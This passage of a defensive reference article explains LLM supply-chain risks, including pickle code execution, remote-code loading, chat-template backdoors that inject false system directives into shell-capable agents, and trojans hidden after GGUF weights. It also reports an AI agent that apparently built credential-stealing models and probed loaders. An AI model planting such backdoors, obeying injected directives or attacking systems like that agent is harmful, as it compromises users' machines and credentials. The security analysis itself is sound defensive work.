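# Supply-Chain Risk Detection for Large Language Models

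## What an organisation takes on when it uses someone else's model

Supply-chain risk detection for large language models is the set of checks an organisation runs to find malicious code, planted behaviour, false identity and vulnerable software in the models it takes from others. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and even a fairly small model has several billion of them. Most organisations cannot afford to train such a model from scratch, so they download one that somebody else trained, download a copy that a third party has adapted, or pay a provider to run one and send their text to the provider over the internet.

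An organisation that uses someone else's model takes on more than the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, says the third-party parts of such a system include the model itself ("hosted or downloaded"), the training datasets, the software libraries, the hosting platforms, and the plugins that connect the model to other tools. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use "LLM supply chain" for all the components, people and dependencies in a model's life. A weakness in any of them can affect the organisation using the model.

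### What a model repository contains

An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run. Developers publish most of these models on public sites called model hubs, the best known of which is Hugging Face. Each model has its own repository there, which is in effect a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all the space. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes, which publishers usually split across several files. The other files seldom total more than a few tens of megabytes.

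A program called a loader reads these files and rebuilds the model in memory. It starts with the configuration, a short text file that gives the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary. The loader uses this to build an empty model of the right shape, then fills in the weights. The format of the weights matters for security because the older pickle format can also carry instructions that run when someone opens the file, whereas safetensors files hold only numbers and their labels.

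The next component is the tokenizer, which cuts the user's text into fragments called tokens and uses a table to convert each one into an integer the model can process. If somebody swapped two entries in that table, the model would receive a different sentence from the one the user typed.

A model trained for conversation also relies on a fixed input layout, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. A small script called the chat template, usually written in the templating language Jinja, produces this layout on every request. The template can add text that the user did not write and the application does not display, so editing it can change how the model behaves without changing any weights.

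Most repositories don't need to include code, because the common loaders already support the common model designs. When a publisher releases a new design, the repository may include Python files that define it, and an entry in the configuration directs the loader to them. Hugging Face's loading library, Transformers, runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The publisher's code then runs with all the permissions of the person who loaded the model.

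The last part is the model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model's origin, training, licence and test results. The loader does not use it, but people do, and they tend to trust it too much. The non-profit security foundation OWASP warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in its list of ten leading risks, that model cards "offer no guarantees on the origin of the model".

Some downloads contain the same parts in a single file instead of a folder. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the weights, settings and chat template this way. To see them, a reviewer needs a tool that can list the fields inside the file.

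### Three ways to depend on a third party

An organisation that downloads weights from the original developer can examine the model most thoroughly. It can read the configuration, the template and any code, then open the files and test the model on an isolated machine for as long as it likes. It can also keep that exact version, so that earlier test results still apply. It cannot determine how the model will behave by reading the weights, and it usually cannot examine the training data, since most developers of open-weight models do not release it.

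Many downloads are versions of a model that someone other than its developer has changed. That person may have trained the model further on a special subject, or published an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. Others merge two models into one, or quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine. A single download can have passed through all these steps, each done by a different person. The user has every file of the finished copy and can run the same inspections on it, but can't see the steps in between. Often the only evidence that the copy descends from the model in its name is the uploader's word. OWASP identifies merging and shared conversion services as places where an attacker can slip a change into a model. Merged models have also topped a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, according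 to OWASP, so a model's popularity doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the steps that produced it.

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the customer never holds its files. The customer reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer can inspect the answers, the documentation and the contract, but not the weights, the template or the serving software, and the provider may replace any of these three without the customer noticing. The provider can also change its terms. In one OWASP scenario, an operator rewrites its privacy policy so that customers must opt out to keep their data out of the next round of training.

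Using a hosted model almost entirely removes the danger that a malicious model file will attack the customer's machine, because that machine never opens the file. The provider takes on that risk, and the customer depends on the provider. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can study the published files but has no direct way to confirm that the host is running them.

### Four failures that need different checks

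The most familiar risk is code in the model's files that attacks the machine. It runs when the model loads or soon after, and it can steal passwords or open a way into the network. The model may still answer every question well, so testing its answers won't reveal the problem. Someone has to examine the files before they are loaded.

Planted or degraded behaviour causes harm through the model's output, not by compromising the machine that runs it. Planted behaviours include backdoors, which appear only when a particular input is present. Degradation can happen without an attacker, since careless retraining or compression can also weaken a model's safeguards. OWASP cites PoisonGPT, which got past Hugging Face's safety features after its makers directly altered its parameters to make it spread misinformation. A file scanner, which looks for signs of harmful code in model files, would be correct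 to pass such a model because its file contains none.

A model may also not match its description. An attacker can pose as a publisher by taking over its account or opening one with a similar name. OWASP describes a case in which an attacker exploits demand for WizardLM, a model withdrawn from public release, by uploading a fake under the same name. Uploaders can also carelessly name the wrong base model or licence.

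Vulnerable software around a model can put an organisation at risk even if nobody has tampered with the model. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the loader, the serving program or a library they depend on. OWASP's example is ShadowRay, an attack that affected many servers running Ray, a framework that many companies use to manage AI infrastructure. Research has neglected this risk. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, complain that most risk assessments look only at the model or the data.

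Wang and colleagues give the best idea of its size. They gathered vulnerability reports from January 2023 to October 2024 and ended up with 529 across 75 well-known projects. Half (50.3%) were in what they call the application layer, the programs that connect models to users and tools, and 42.7% were in the model layer. The model layer is also software: training frameworks, compression tools, and serving programs such as Ollama. The study does not cover flaws in model weights. The split also partly reflects where bounty hunters chose to look, because two-thirds of the 597 reports that the researchers labelled by hand came from huntr, a site that pays people to find bugs in AI software.

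The table sets the parts of a model against these failures.

| Component | What can go wrong | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, as a file | Harmful code runs when the loader opens it | File scan before loading; use of data-only formats |
| Weights, as numbers | Planted or degraded behaviour | Tests of the model's output; search for backdoors |
| Python code in the repository | Harmful code runs with the user's permissions | Code review; loading with outside code switched off |
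| Configuration | An entry directs the loader to unwanted code | Reading the file; comparison with the original |
| Tokenizer | Altered tables change what the model receives | Comparison with the original |
| Chat template | Hidden instructions enter every conversation | Reading the script; comparison with the original |
| Model card, name and account | The model is not what it claims to be | Signatures, hashes and checks on the publisher |
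| Adapter, merged or quantised copy | Changed behaviour; false claim of descent | Tracing to the base model; tests of the finished combination |
| Loader, serving program and libraries | An attacker exploits a known flaw | Inventory of versions matched against vulnerability lists |
| Hosted model | Unannounced change of model or of terms | Contract review; repeated tests through the API |

One bad model can fail in several rows at once. The fake WizardLM in OWASP's scenario has a false name and contains malware and backdoors. A clean result in one row is no evidence about the others.

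From here on, a supply-chain scan means the whole set of checks on a model's files, origin and software dependencies, and for signs of tampering. A file scan is only one part of it. Content testing measures how often a model's responses to a chosen set of prompts are harmful, biased or false, or reveal private information. Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make a model break its rules, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes).

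### Where ordinary software checks stop

Security teams already have routines for software that others wrote, and some of these work unchanged on models. The simplest is checking a file's hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters in the common SHA-256 scheme, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. This works as well on 16 gigabytes of weights as on a page of code. If the string matches the one the publisher listed, the user has the file the publisher meant to release.

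A matching hash does not establish who published the model or whether it was sound in the first place. Someone who uploads a poisoned model can list the correct hash for it. Hashes also fail on adapted copies, because legitimate quantisation changes the file just as tampering does. OWASP recommends using digital signatures alongside hashes. A signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular key, which helps identify the publisher but does not show whether the model is sound.

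Lists of known vulnerabilities apply only partly to models. Each entry in the main public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), describes a flaw in a particular product, normally with the versions it affects. A team that keeps an inventory of its software can check it against the catalogue and install the fixes. This is routine for loaders and libraries, although Wang and colleagues found fixes for only 56.7% of the vulnerabilities they studied, and 8% of those fixes did not work. The approach works poorly for weights because a backdoor has no version number at which it begins and ends, a copy of a model under a new name will match no entry, and the remedy is usually to use another model. Some inventories, known as AI bills of materials, cover models and data as well as software, but OWASP's 2025 entry still described them as an emerging area.

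Reading source code has no real equivalent for models. A programmer can follow source code line by line and find where it sends a password to a stranger. OWASP's entry calls models "binary black boxes" for which static inspection (examining a model without running it) offers little assurance. If anything, models are harder to inspect than compiled programs. A disassembler turns a compiled program back into instructions that an expert can read, but no tool yet turns a full set of weights back into the rules the model follows. Researchers can search weights for statistical traces of tampering, but this falls far short of reading them as a programmer reads code.

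The remaining option is to run the model and watch what it does, but a tester cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 32,000 years. Any practical test covers only a sample, so evidence about a model's origin matters more than it would for software that a reviewer could read.

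### How OWASP defines the category

OWASP's 2025 supply-chain entry covers weaknesses that affect "the integrity of training data, models, and deployment platforms". It includes licence conflicts, unmaintained models, tampered models inside phone apps, and unclear terms from companies that run hosted models, as well as outdated libraries, suspect models and malicious adapters. OWASP covers backdoors in both this entry and a separate one on data and model poisoning, and acknowledges the overlap. A team that works only from the supply-chain entry could therefore miss part of the backdoor problem.

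OWASP (2026) published the next edition on 3 August 2026. According to SC Media, which wrote about the list in partnership with the OWASP project, the supply-chain entry covers the risk that attackers could poison, tamper with or replace third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts, as well as conventional software dependencies. Its scope is much the same as in 2025. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in the new edition that puts supply chain in the outer ring, among the points of entry, and leaked data, runaway costs and misinformation at the centre, as the eventual harm. The list treats the model as a component inside an application. OWASP has a companion list for models that use tools and act on their own.

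US procurement law uses "supply chain risk" differently, to mean a supplier that the government may exclude from its contracts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defeated one such designation in a California court in August 2026 and lost its challenge to another before a Washington appeals court in September. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear the case.

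OWASP ranked supply-chain risk fifth in an earlier edition of its list, third in 2025 and fourth in 2026. The latest drop means less than it seems to, because excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system too much power to act, rose from sixth to third and pushed supply chain and poisoning down one place each.

The method also changed. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the 2026 edition gave the vote 75% of the weight and gave the other 25% to incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The project leads deliberately kept the incidents' share small so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn practitioners' judgement.

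On incident records alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten, which OWASP attributes to heavy spending on defence. Supply-chain incidents are also hard to count, because databases include library flaws that someone has reported but not backdoors that nobody has noticed. The supply chain's fourth place is therefore better evidence of how much practitioners worry about it than of how often incidents occur.

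## How a downloaded model can carry harmful code or instructions

Several files in a model repository can harm the person who downloads it. A pickle file can run a command while the model is loading. Python code in the repository normally runs only if the user permits it. A chat template shapes the input to every reply, but it usually only changes the text the model reads, so the harm depends on what the model, or the person reading its answer, does next.

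| Route | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Instructions among the weights | The loader carries them out while it rebuilds the model | A command runs with the user's permissions |
| Python files in the repository | A configuration entry that points to the files | The loading library runs them if the user allows outside code | The publisher's code runs, often before any weights load |
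| Chat template | Extra text, sometimes with a condition attached | The template adds the text to the conversation | A changed answer, or a command that an agent carries out |
| Data at the end of a GGUF file | A program placed after the last weights | The loader ignores it | Nothing, until some other command extracts and starts it |

### How a pickle file runs code

A model in memory is a structure of objects nested inside other objects. Python's pickle format saves this structure as a series of short instructions that rebuild it when a program runs them in order. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a code-based format, in contrast to data-based formats such as safetensors and GGUF, whose contents have to fit a fixed layout. Pickle is old and risky, but the study still found it in 9.3% of the popular Hugging Face repositories it examined.

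The part of Python that follows the recipe is a small stack machine. It keeps intermediate results in a pile, adding new items to the top and taking items off the top when an instruction uses them. Most instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the pile. Qin and colleagues identify three kinds as sensitive: those that import a function or class from Python's libraries, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object.

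A harmless file can contain all three. Suppose someone saves a dictionary (a list of labelled values) with a single entry, the label "bias" and the number 0.5. PyTorch, the framework behind most language models, saves weights in a dictionary of much the same kind, only with far larger blocks of numbers. When a program opens the file, the machine goes through these steps:

| Step | Kind of instruction | What the machine does | The pile afterwards |
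|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import | Reads a name from the file and fetches `OrderedDict`, a type of dictionary in Python's standard library | `OrderedDict` |
| 2 | Add | Puts an empty list of arguments on top | `OrderedDict`, empty arguments |
| 3 | Call | Takes both off, calls `OrderedDict` with those arguments and puts the result back | An empty dictionary |
| 4 | Add | Puts the label on top | Empty dictionary, "bias" |
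| 5 | Add | Puts the number on top | Empty dictionary, "bias", 0.5 |
| 6 | Alter | Takes off the label and number and stores them in the dictionary | A dictionary in which "bias" is 0.5 |
| 7 | Stop | Returns the top item to the program that opened the file | Nothing |

Steps 1 to 3 are dangerous because the file names what to import, and the machine does not check whether it is related to models. Python's libraries include functions that pass a line of text to the operating system as a command. If the file named one of those functions and supplied a command as its argument, step 3 would run the command. The remaining instructions could then build a working model, and the user would notice nothing.

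Step 6 is harmless here because it changes a dictionary that the file has just created. The same kind of instruction can also change objects that existed before loading began, including some that other parts of the program rely on. Qin and colleagues therefore treat alteration as a separate form of attack, in which a file can do damage by changing something the program uses later.

People have used the import-and-call route on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models found by ReversingLabs, a security company. When either model was loaded, its code identified the operating system and opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The victim's machine starts the connection because firewalls tend to block incoming connections and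 allow outgoing ones. Screenshots of the repositories suggest that they had been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method.

A cruder case followed in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports a repository that posed as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. The repository held no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell, and it was downloaded 108 times in three days. Checking the file size would have exposed it, because even half a billion weights at two bytes each take up a gigabyte.

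One defence is to keep the pickle format but limit what the machine may import. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, through a setting named `weights_only`. The loader has a list of permitted imports, including `OrderedDict`, and stops if a file contains any other import. It would load the toy file above but reject a file that imports a function for running commands.

Restricting imports can also block harmless models, because some of them need unusual imports too. Qin and colleagues cite the evaluation of PickleBall, another restricted loader, which failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. Most of the failures (36) were YOLO models, which find objects in images and need custom Python code to rebuild some of their parts. A user whose model is blocked can switch the restriction off, but this restores the full danger.

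### What safetensors takes away

Safetensors closes this route by storing no instructions. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file contains the weights. The toy dictionary would become a header entry for "bias" followed by a few bytes that encode 0.5.

The loader's own code determines what it builds, and the file only supplies the contents. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so if an attacker wrote a command into the header, the loader would treat it as the name of a block of weights. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file that the listed blocks do not fill exactly. An attacker therefore can't attach a program to the end of the file,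 although GGUF allows this.

A model's weights can still encode a backdoor or even a program. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 research project that wrote malware into the least significant bits of a model's weights, where it barely affects their values. The loader copies such a program into memory as part of the weights but never runs it, so the attacker needs a separate way to extract and start it.

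Converting a pickle file to safetensors requires opening it, which runs any harmful instructions it contains. An organisation that converts models itself should do so on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and no network connection. The format of the weights doesn't affect the rest of the repository, which may still contain Python files and a chat template.

### Python files and the switch that allows them

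The `auto_map` configuration entry specifies which of a repository's Python files the Transformers library should use for a given job, such as building the model or preparing its input.

If the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true, the library downloads that file and imports it. Importing a Python file runs its statements, except those inside functions that haven't been called. Harmful code can therefore run before the library reads any weights, even if the weights are in a safe format or don't exist.

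If the option is off, the library won't run the code, and the model usually fails to load. The option provides no other protection, such as isolating the code, limiting what it may do, or checking it for anything suspicious. People turn it on because a model they want won't work otherwise, and often because they are following instructions in the model card.

Permission also carries over to later versions. A publisher, or a thief with the publisher's password, can replace a harmless file with a harmful one after users have read the original. Users can prevent this by pinning the revision, which means telling the library to fetch one exact version of the repository, identified by a long code, instead of the current one. The organisation then has to reread the Python files only when it moves to a new version.

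The switch works only if the library enforces it correctly. A library first checks whether loading a model will involve outside code, then loads the model. If the two steps use different sets of files, the check can miss the publisher's code and the loader can run it without permission. Flaws of this kind came to light in July 2026 in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. Any library that checks a repository in one step and loads it in another can make the same mistake. Even with the switch off, users still need an up-to-date library, and an isolated machine the first time they load a model from an unknown publisher.

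### An AI agent that published credential-stealing models

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account used several of these routes in a single repository. The account published a model named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, presented as a tuned copy of one of Meta's small Llama models, but the files were there to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by JFrog, a software security company.

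The configuration used `auto_map` to point to the attacker's Python files, so anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` enabled would have run them. Two pickle files contained the same code, as a second way to run it. The chat template contained a third attack, meant to escape the template engine and run commands on the machine.

Ordinary defences would have stopped these attacks on a well-maintained machine. PyTorch's default setting blocks the two pickle files, and Transformers renders templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops this kind of escape. The Python files needed the user's permission to run. The people at risk were those who had granted that permission, had an old version of PyTorch or had turned off its restriction, or used serving software that rendered templates without a sandbox.

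Once running, the code collected environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. Servers commonly use them to supply passwords and keys. The code also looked for the token that lets a program act inside a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs many programs together. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository through the hub's normal upload interface.

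Sending the stolen data to Hugging Face makes the theft hard to spot on the network. A machine that loads models from Hugging Face must be able to contact the site, so a rule that blocks unfamiliar addresses would have let the data out. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

The first machine the code compromised was the one the attacker had used to create it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran there and published the machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a task list. JFrog concluded from these with high confidence that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent built to attack computer systems and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The task list showed that the agent was also working on other jobs, including a phishing server. JFrog has not identified the person who was directing it.

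Five hours after uploading the first model, the same account had changed its name and uploaded a new model, `mistral-7b-utterance`. Between the two, it uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would react. The new model had no weights or pickle files, so its code could run only through the configuration, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The code searched for settings and folders that seem to belong to one model-serving platform.

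Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that any real victim's data had arrived. The case is therefore weak evidence of damage, but better evidence of how easily an attacker can keep trying under new names. None of the techniques was new, and an agent can work through a failed attempt and publish a revised one within an afternoon.

### How a chat template can add instructions

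The template in JFrog's case tried to run code on the machine. Templates can do this when a serving program renders them with the ordinary Jinja engine, which can give them access to Python. Sandboxes and restricted template engines mostly prevent this. For example, llama.cpp, which runs GGUF models on ordinary computers, renders templates without Python. But a template can also do harm without running code, by adding text to the conversation. Sandboxes don't stop this because templates are meant to add text.

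Suppose a template adds the sentence "Answer in French" to the system prompt whenever the latest message includes the word "recipe". The system prompt is the opening block of text in which an application gives the model its instructions. When a user asks for a soup recipe, the template combines the markers, the altered system prompt and the question into one text and passes it to the model, which answers in French. The chat window shows the question and the answer but not the added sentence. A question without the word "recipe", such as one about the weather, gets a normal answer in English.

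The model works properly throughout. Its developers trained it to follow the system prompt, and it can't distinguish the application's text in that prompt from the template's. An attacker would follow the same steps but insert a harmful instruction instead of a harmless sentence. This is a backdoor because it has a trigger and planted behaviour, even though the original developer's weights are unchanged.

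A backdoor is easier to plant in a model's chat template than in its weights. To plant one in the weights, an attacker has to alter billions of numbers while keeping the model working, usually by training it further. The template is stored as text in the same GGUF file as the weights. Fogel and colleagues point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) that anyone with standard file-editing tools can therefore change it, without access to the training or to the machines that run the model.

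Whether a hash check detects an edited chat template depends on where the template is stored and which files are checked. A GGUF file contains the template, so editing the template changes the file's hash. In a safetensors repository, the template is in a separate file, usually `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. Editing it leaves the hashes of the weight files unchanged, so a team that checks only those files would miss the edit.

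Security researchers described the problem well before anyone reported an attack. In July 2025, Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, showed in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that instructions could be hidden in GGUF templates. Two academic papers followed in February 2026. According to Düzgün's account, Fogel and colleagues tested the method on 18 models and four inference engines (the programs that run a model), and included triggers that stay inactive until a certain phrase appears. The spread across engines means the weakness lies in how chat models receive their input, so patching a single program cannot fix it.

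*BadTemplate* (2026) finds that instructions a template places in the system prompt are considerably more effective than older attacks that put them elsewhere in the input, because models give the system prompt priority. The paper offers one variant of the attack that works on single words and another that works on whole sentences, and neither needs retraining.

Users can't just delete the template, because each family of models learned its own markers in training and tends to answer badly when given the wrong ones. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* shows how the formats of two recent families, Gemma 4 and LFM2, differ. Users can instead replace the template in a third party's copy with the one the original developer published. Some programs, including llama.cpp, accept a separate template file and ignore the one inside the model. A template is also short enough to read,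 and a reviewer should look for sentences in plain language and for conditions that depend on what the user has typed.

### Why an agent with shell access raises the stakes

In an ordinary chat, an injected instruction can only make the model produce text. The text may be false or recommend something harmful, but it can't affect the computer unless a person acts on it. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools without a person carrying out each step. The model writes a request, such as a command to run, and the program carries it out and returns the result. An agent has shell access if one of its tools can run any command that the agent's user account could run.

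If an agent program can run commands for the model, a few lines in a template can be enough to take over a machine. When the user types an everyday question, the template adds an instruction that appears to come from the system. The model responds with a request to run a command, and the agent program runs it. The command can do whatever the account is permitted to do, from reading files to installing software. The agent may call the model dozens of times during one task, and the template shapes the input each time.

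Fogel and colleagues had included hijacking an agent's tools in their tests. In November 2026 Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, found the same pattern in three models on Hugging Face. The account timdedid had published identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, under names that would appeal to people working in security. When the user's last message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system directive that ordered the agent to download a script and run it out of sight.

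KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the attack also required the model to follow the directive and the agent to be free to run the command. An agent that asks for approval before each command gives the user a chance to notice that a question about a network protocol, for example, has led to a download. Many people turn such approvals off because they interrupt the work. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody outside the attack has established what it would have done.

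The trigger phrase "What is" was a poor choice for hiding the backdoor. Many questions begin with it, so the backdoor would have fired often, in tests as well as in use. A rarer phrase would be much harder to find by testing the model, but just as visible to someone who reads the template.

### A program hidden behind the weights

The other two models Düzgün found had both a poisoned template and a complete Windows program inside the model file. A GGUF file can carry such a program because of how loaders read the format. The file begins with a header and a set of labelled settings, including the template. Next comes a table that lists the position of every block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. A loader reads weights only from the positions in the table, so anything after the last block has no effect on the model, and no loader warns about it.

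An account named Mir2k placed a trojan of about 11 megabytes in that space in two models advertised as free of the usual refusals. The trojan gives an attacker remote control of the machine. It can steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and the screen, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer is idle.

Downloading and loading either model did not start the trojan, because the loader never reads the part of the file that contains it. The attacker needed someone to extract the trojan, so the template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of commands. A user who copied that line into PowerShell, the Windows command program, would have extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

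The attack works only if the user runs the command, but people who run models on their own computers often paste commands that a model gives them, and this one appeared at the top of an otherwise normal answer. Each half of the attack looks fairly harmless to a reviewer who examines it alone, because the extra data never runs by itself and the line of commands only uses a trojan already on the disk, so it downloads nothing. Düzgün found no earlier public report of the combination.

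The timing made the attack even harder to catch. Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates only on 26 November. Someone who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, then received the harmful version with the next update. Copies from before the change contain the trojan but not the instruction that leads a user to start it. The account had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, apparently for later use.

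### What the Malspark scan counted

Düzgün found these five models by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of those repositories contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. A scanner does not have to fetch all of that, because the template is near the start of a GGUF file and any extra data is at the end. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, and Malspark analysed their text without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

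By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads, with 1,488 for one Mir2k model, 458 for the other, and 482 for the three timdedid copies combined. Düzgün's post is titled "2400+ Victims", but the evidence in it does not support that claim. Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, as Düzgün acknowledges, and one person can download a model several times. Many of the Mir2k downloads may also predate the harmful template, and even the later ones did nothing until somebody ran the command. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

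Accounts differ on when Hugging Face removed the models. Düzgün's post of 27 November lists all five as still online. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them, by which time the download count had reached 2,807. KIberblick queried the hub's own interface on 29 November and found all five disabled. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, gives the same download count but dates the full removal to 29 November. Given Faisal's earlier report, the models were gone by the 28th, and the 29th is probably the day others confirmed it.

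The removal did not cover every copy. On 29 November, a timdedid model was still available from Ollama, which runs its own library of models, and its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the model without downloading it, by comparing the SHA-256 hash that Ollama lists for the file with the one in Düzgün's post. Anyone who had already downloaded one of the five models from Hugging Face also still had it. An organisation therefore has to search its own disks and internal model stores for files that match the published hashes, which stay the same even if a file is renamed.

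The scan found five models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. That rate includes only what the scan's rules could recognise, so it does not measure the share of GGUF models that are dangerous. The rules covered suspicious templates and data in places that loaders do not read, but could not have found a backdoor in the weights. The scan also covered the hub on only a single day, and the date mattered because both Mir2k templates were clean before 26 November. Until then, a scan could have detected those models only from the data at the end of their files.

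Templates are particularly hard to write rules for. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a large study of GGUF templates by a company that makes data-analysis software, found that nearly all GGUF models carry one, and had to use its own definition of "concerning". Harmless templates contain conditions, for instance to handle tools, and many add a default system prompt. A rule that flagged every condition or added sentence would therefore flag a large part of the hub. A rule that looks for commands and downloads would catch both of November's attackers, but could miss a template that recommends a certain company's products whenever the user asks what to buy.

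## How file scanners inspect a model and how often they err

People who build scanners for pickle files have much the same problem as those who write rules for chat templates, because harmless and malicious files both work by importing and calling functions. A scanner can miss a malicious file or raise a false alarm on a harmless one, and changes that reduce one kind of error often increase the other.

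### How common pickle still is

In their October 2026 study of DITTO, a scanner they built, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them, the 9.3% mentioned earlier. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

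An earlier study, *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a far higher share, with pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. It included popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues included only new ones, so the two figures don't show a collapse in pickle's use. Pickle is now uncommon in new repositories, but people still download old models in large numbers. In March 2025, repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month.

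Large language models are less exposed to pickle files than most models, since leading developers now publish their weights as safetensors or GGUF files. But someone who adapts one of these models can add pickle files again. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file containing the training settings. The model runs without that file, so users can skip downloading it.

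### Lists of forbidden and permitted imports

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without executing them and compare the name of every import with a list. For its own scan, Hugging Face reads the instructions with a tool from Python's standard library.

A denylist contains forbidden imports, and an allowlist contains permitted ones. A scanner using either list would pass the toy dictionary file described earlier and flag a file that imports a function for running commands. But a denylist lets through any function its writer didn't consider, while an allowlist flags it.

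Protect AI's *ModelScan*, an open-source tool that reads pickle and several other model formats, relies mainly on a denylist of dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, and it flagged 16 of the harmless ones and missed nine of the malicious ones. Lengthening the list would not easily eliminate the misses. The security company Trail of Bits argues that a complete denylist would have to name every dangerous function in practically every Python library, and new libraries appear all the time.

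Trail of Bits makes Fickling, which uses an allowlist. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains how the company compiled the list from the imports in 3,000 pickle files, taken from the most popular Hugging Face repositories. An import qualified only if it could not do any of the following:

- run code, or lead to code running;
- read or change the attributes or items of an object;
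- import other Python objects or get hold of ones already loaded;
- start another round of unpickling.

A fairly short list is enough in practice because most popular models use the same few imports. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. The test was easy, though, because the company made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into the safe ones. The company also does not report whether the safe files were separate from the 3,000 it had used to write the list.

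Qin and colleagues got a very different result, with Fickling flagging 99.5% of the harmless files it could read. They probably tested a different part of the tool. Trail of Bits' documentation, *Fickling*, describes an allowlist for machine-learning files and a separate, general safety check for any pickle file. Qin and colleagues say the default list they tested permits little beyond basic Python types such as `set` and `bool`, which would rule out almost any real model. A team that installs Fickling therefore has to turn on the machine-learning mode, and neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the tool's error rate on that team's models.

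PickleScan uses both an allowlist and a denylist. It passes imports on the allowlist, reports those on the denylist as dangerous, and marks the rest as suspicious. It is therefore less likely than a denylist alone to miss attacks that use unlisted imports, but it also flags harmless models that use them.

The tool's documentation, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, includes a sample report on a model that imports `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code. The report lists the import and gives a count of one infected file. It does not show what the model does with `eval`, so a reviewer has to open the file to find out.

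No list of function names can perfectly separate safe models from malicious ones, because some functions have both good and bad uses. One example is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. YOLO image models use it when rebuilding the component that detects objects, and attackers can use it too. A scanner that checks only function names must either flag all those YOLO models or ignore a function that appears in attacks.

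### Tracing the instructions without running them

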